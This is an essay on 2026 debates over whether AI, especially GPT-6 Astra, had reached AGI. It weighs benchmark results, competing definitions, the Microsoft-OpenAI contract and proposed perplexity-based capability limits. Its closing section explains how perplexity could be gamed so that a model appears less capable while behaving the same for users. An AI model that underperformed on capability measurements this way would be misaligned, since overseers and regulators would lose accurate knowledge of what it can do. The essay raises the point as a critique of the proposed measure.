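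That result is useful, but it doesn't show that behavior is the wrong thing to measure. Unwarranted confidence is a behavior, so a tester who scored confidence along with the ratings would have caught the difference without examining internal workings.

Another objection is that Chen and colleagues compare people and models only by their outputs, even though engineers built the models and know that they trained them to predict text. But knowing the training goal doesn't reveal everything a trained network can do. Webb knew how OpenAI had trained GPT-3, and its success at abstract problems still contradicted his predictions.

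*Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the commentary for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", though its main objection is to the question itself. The slip matters because a reader can grant that a chat model has some general intelligence, as a child does, without agreeing that it meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter or could replace an office worker.

In March Jensen Huang of Nvidia said on Lex Fridman's podcast that AGI had been achieved. Fridman had asked when an AI could start a technology company and build it into one worth $1 billion. Huang thought it already could, but added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," so a company that succeeded only briefly would count. Fortune (2026) points out that this test is more specific than most definitions of AGI and also narrower, since a successful company may not need the full range of human abilities.

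### September: Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday, September 3. OpenAI president Greg Brockman was more tentative about it than the headlines were. He told Stratechery before the launch, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after it. Fried reports that at the press briefing he said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model." According to Siegler, he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

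A claim about most people's thresholds for AGI is partly a prediction about public opinion. A survey could confirm or refute it whether Astra met every published definition or none.

Huang was less guarded, posting on Sunday that AGI had arrived. He credited Astra's training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Fortune reports that an earlier post, which he deleted, gave the number as 300,000. The same announcement promised 400,000 more chips (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). He didn't mention the billion-dollar company test or any other.

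Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, since his company sells AI chips. That incentive is a good reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't count against the claim itself.

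Marcus had been more positive about the model itself in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), written on launch day. He called it impressive and, by multiple reports, a genuine advance. He was especially pleased that Astra wrote down symbolic models of the games it played, because he had argued for years that AI needed them. He wanted to know how robust this ability was, and he expected Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

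### What the game scores measure

ARC Prize ran Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games in two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, software built around OpenAI's features keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize also tested Astra at different reasoning-effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
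|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with its reasoning kept than at the highest setting with only notes. So the difference between the two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, comes mostly from memory within a game. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

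It isn't clear which setup is fairer. People don't lose their train of thought after every move, so letting the model keep its reasoning between moves is closer to how the human players worked. But ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies' models and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under it, which Astra fell well short of doing.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% for Astra, 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Astra's score has a footnote about the special setup, which makes the scores harder to compare. If the other models used the standard setup, the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still about twice the score of Opus 5.

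The comparison with humans is more impressive. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. At maximum effort, with its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledged that it had been wrong.

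ARC Prize's definition of AGI, though, covers *any* skill a human can acquire. The games have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite end, and ARC Prize notes that they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Counting actions measures only the experience a player needs inside a game. It leaves out what Astra learned in training, which would go in the denominator of Chollet's formula. Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

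### Paid work and the levels table

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a closer test of OpenAI's charter definition. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as animations, architectural plans and small games, and reviewers judge whether the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

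In November 2026 Anthropic published newer scores in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra got about 21%, and Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, got 41.3%.

If a system were exactly as good as the freelancers, reviewers should prefer its work about half the time, and ties would push its score above 50%. So a score of 21% is well below a typical professional's on this sample, and 41.3% is still somewhat below. The sample also excludes all physical work and jobs that involve teamwork or talking to the client, so even 100% wouldn't establish that a system met the charter's definition. Still, the best published score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months.

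It also shows that the announcements had little to do with how the models ranked. Fable 5.2 did twice as well as the model Huang had declared to be AGI. Even on launch day, Astra didn't lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests and was the broadest measure in OpenAI's own post. Astra scored 61.2, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7 and Claude Opus 5 at 63.1, and slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9. Anyone who counts Astra as AGI because of its general performance across benchmarks should probably count the other three as well, in which case AGI didn't arrive on September 3.

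Applying Morris and colleagues' levels table requires a percentile among skilled adults for each of a wide range of tasks, which no developer publishes. The comparison is hardly necessary for the hardest FrontierMath problems, where Astra's score is near-perfect. But OpenAI also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. A score of 41.4% could be above or below the median professional's.

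Astra clearly reaches "Emerging", as ChatGPT did in 2023. "Competent" is harder to judge, because Astra's results on freelance projects count against it while its results in mathematics and programming count in its favor. Morris and colleagues also consider whether a system knows its own limits, and on one of OpenAI's internal tests Astra misdescribed what it could do about a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. I think "Competent" is arguable for work done at a computer and unproven beyond it.

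### Memory, and ten tasks from a bet

No grader has published a total for Astra on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities. The most useful score would be the one for long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 got zero. OpenAI's post says that in Codex, its programming tool, Astra can keep notes when a session outgrows the amount of text it can handle at once, and can search the earlier text for details it didn't note down. That helps with a long programming job, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard searching a store of text as a way of making up for missing memory, so a strict grader might still give no points. Forrester's reviewers reached a similar view of the games, writing that "the learning dies with the run."

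Marcus proposed a different examination. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The AGI Society notes that they regarded eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks are:

- follow a new film, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions
- answer questions about a new novel's plot and characters
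- write a short biography without making things up
- master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turn any mathematical proof from ordinary language into a form a computer can check
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
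- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize

On September 3 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the tasks. Two of them resemble things Astra has done. It learned unfamiliar games, but these were much simpler than commercial video games. It also turned a long proof into a form that a computer could check, but the task requires doing this for arbitrary proofs. For most of the other tasks, the question is whether an AI can do them reliably, and a few good examples wouldn't settle that.

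The table gathers these results. The verdicts are applications of each definition to published evidence, not official ratings.

| Definition | GPT-6 Astra | Still untested or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia: can figure things out | Meets it | Nothing, since there is no threshold |
| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Does so in the games, with its reasoning kept | Skills outside the games |
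| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | Falls short on freelance projects | Most occupations, and all physical work |
| Morris and colleagues' levels | At least Emerging; Competent is arguable | Percentiles among skilled adults |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities | No total | Memory over days, and most vision and hearing |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | None known by September 3 | Repeated trials of nearly all ten |
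| Understanding or consciousness | Undecided | Everything, for want of an agreed test |

### A model, its tools or a whole company

The name "Astra" refers to several systems with different abilities. ARC Prize tested the model in a third setup, called PRO-LONG, in which it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added programs to handle combat and predict the patrols, and then another to check its predictions against what happened. The human players had no such help, not even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

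Someone who wants work done will care about how the model and its software perform together. A comparison between a machine and a person should give both the same equipment, or at least report the difference. Extra software doesn't always help. Brockman told Stratechery that some of the written instructions OpenAI had painstakingly built up over the year to guide its models now made Astra perform worse.

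Safeguards also make the Astra that OpenAI tested different from the one it sells. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran that test with the safeguards off. The version it sells refuses to write even a demonstration of such an attack. Under Morris and colleagues' rule that potential counts and deployment doesn't, the ability still counts as Astra's, even though a customer who bought Astra as AGI because of that score couldn't use it.

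The largest confusion is between a model's achievements and its maker's. The AGI Society points out that OpenAI's unreleased model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and that Astra only formalized and verified it. Astra does have mathematical results of its own. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced that bound to 240, and Astra helped bring it down to 186.

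OpenAI's charter uses the plural "highly autonomous systems", which would allow the company's systems to be classed together. The idea of a patchwork AGI would also allow this, but only if the systems coordinate themselves. If OpenAI staff chose the problem, gave it to one model and then handed the result to another, people supplied part of the generality. OpenAI hasn't published enough about who did what to determine whether this happened.

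### Has the bar moved?

The consultancy Forrester thinks that AGI is here and that the experts who deny it keep shifting their definition toward superintelligence. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and forecast four stages. It judges that Astra has reached the first stage, "competent". Astra builds tools easily, learns within a single session and is weakest at collaboration.

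To its credit, Forrester wrote down its criteria a year early. But its first stage requires a system only to act effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision". That is close to the usual description of narrow AI and a much lower standard than the level Morris and colleagues also call "Competent". The verdict that "AGI is here" depends heavily on calling that first stage AGI.

Its complaint about Marcus is partly right. Three of the ten tasks call for work that could win a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. A system that did the other seven would still need one of these to reach eight, and very few people ever do any of them. Probably no one person could do eight of the ten, so the bar is higher than matching a well-educated adult. It still isn't a test of superintelligence, because some person can do each task.

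The charge that Marcus *moved* the bar is weaker, because he and Brundage published the tasks some twenty months before Astra. But Marcus had also worked on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, so a critic can fairly call him selective for citing only the standard with the prizes in September.

ARC Prize deliberately replaces its tests as AI catches up. Each version tests for things that people can learn easily and AI can't. Chollet says this process will end, and AGI will be here, when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That standard doesn't change with each new test. ARC Prize also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't make up that caveat afterward.

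Some old tests, such as chess, turned out to be poor evidence of broad ability. Others were good tests of something hard, but passing them did not settle the dispute. In 2023 Bubeck said that a system would remove all ambiguity if it proved theorems that people could not. OpenAI's unreleased model did this with Navier–Stokes, but people still disagreed, because a proof demonstrates depth in mathematics and the dispute is about breadth, reliability and memory.

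Quattrociocchi and colleagues, by contrast, accuse people who claim AGI has arrived of lowering the bar. They describe the original meaning as robust, flexible competence across many environments, and treat economic definitions as a recent dilution. The history doesn't support that very well, since Gubrud, who used the term first, tied it in 1997 to jobs in factories and armies. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also fault behavior-based definitions for ignoring inner processes, but they rely on Legg and Hutter for the original meaning, and that definition ignores inner processes entirely. Their argument about reliability is stronger. Gubrud's commander, the readers of the 2007 book and most people since have imagined a machine they could hand a job to, and a system that fails four freelance projects out of five is not yet such a machine.

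One way to judge a complaint that the standard for AGI keeps changing is to check when someone wrote the standard down. Sequoia and Huang announced their standards, if any, at the same time as they claimed that AGI had arrived.

### The clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, large sums of money depended on one definition of AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its license covered only technology from before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached it. Microsoft would then lose its rights to later technology, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to resist. The two companies reportedly agreed on a test of $100 billion in profit, which made the threshold easier to check but measured commercial success rather than intelligence.

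In October 2025 they changed the arrangement. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032, even for models that came after AGI. Some terms still depended on the panel:

- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft would end when the panel confirmed AGI.
- Microsoft's access to confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.
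- Until AGI, developers who wanted OpenAI's models through its programming interface would have to get them on Microsoft's cloud.

The panel solved one problem by preventing either company from deciding alone. But the announcement did not list the panel's members or include a definition of AGI. The experts would have had to choose among the same definitions as everyone else, with billions of dollars depending on their answer and lawyers for both companies ready to dispute it.

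In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a fixed total, and it can sell its models through any cloud provider. It released Astra on Amazon's cloud as well as Microsoft's. When Brockman said in September that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, his statement therefore didn't end any payments or require a panel to verify it.

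### Who else could decide

Governments haven't taken on the job of deciding whether a model is AGI. Brockman pointed to a US review of Astra before its release, but that review is voluntary, and the government disclaims any role in clearing models in advance, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Europe has no check before release. Its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model already on the market to find out whether the developer is complying or whether the model poses systemic risks. The Act never uses the term AGI, so the Commission could do this without deciding whether the model qualifies.

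A framework published in June 2026 is meant for judging definitions of AGI rather than AI systems. It includes a score for each definition and an audit of the people who wrote it. The audit is the more unusual part, and the claims of 2026 show why someone might want it, because people on both sides have an interest in the answer. Huang's company sells chips, Brockman runs a company that sells models, and Sequoia owns part of Brockman's company. Among the sceptics, Marcus has money and a long public record at stake, and ARC Prize needs people to think its next test is worth taking. Google DeepMind builds models that would be rated using its own levels table.

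Readers can use an audit like this to decide whose definition to examine closely, but not to decide which definition is right, because an interested party may still have the best argument. The scores can't show which is right either, because somebody must choose the criteria and their weights. Giving most weight to ease of measurement will favor a list of abilities, while emphasizing relevance to employment will favor something like the definition in OpenAI's charter. People would find it about as hard to agree on the scoring as on the definition.

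### Limits that don't mention AGI

By the end of the year, some of the people who had argued over the term "AGI" were negotiating limits on AI without using it. On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them as they learn more. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

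Limits need a yardstick, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For N words the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the model gave the words of a three-word passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

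The measure has some advantages. It gives one number that reflects knowledge of many subjects, and nobody has to choose a list of jobs or abilities. A tester can also calculate it with little computing power for any model whose probabilities are available.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also wrote that it is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks. This can make it a much better programmer or agent without making it better at predicting text, so a developer that had reached the limit could stop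 improving the predictions and put its computing power into reinforcement learning.

Gaming would also differ from gaming on an ordinary benchmark, because a developer facing a cap wants its model to look *less* capable. Simple software could do this by changing the model's probabilities. Suppose a model always gives the right next word a probability of 50%, for a perplexity of 2. Cutting this to 25% and spreading the remainder thinly over many other words would double the perplexity to 4. The right word would still be the model's first choice, so a user who always took the first choice would notice no difference.

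The proposal also needs a comparison with people if its limits are to set how far AI may exceed human ability. For *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had people play the prediction game in 2022. Even small models of the time beat them, though those models could hardly hold a conversation. Perplexity can rank models, but by this measure AI passed the human level before ChatGPT came out.
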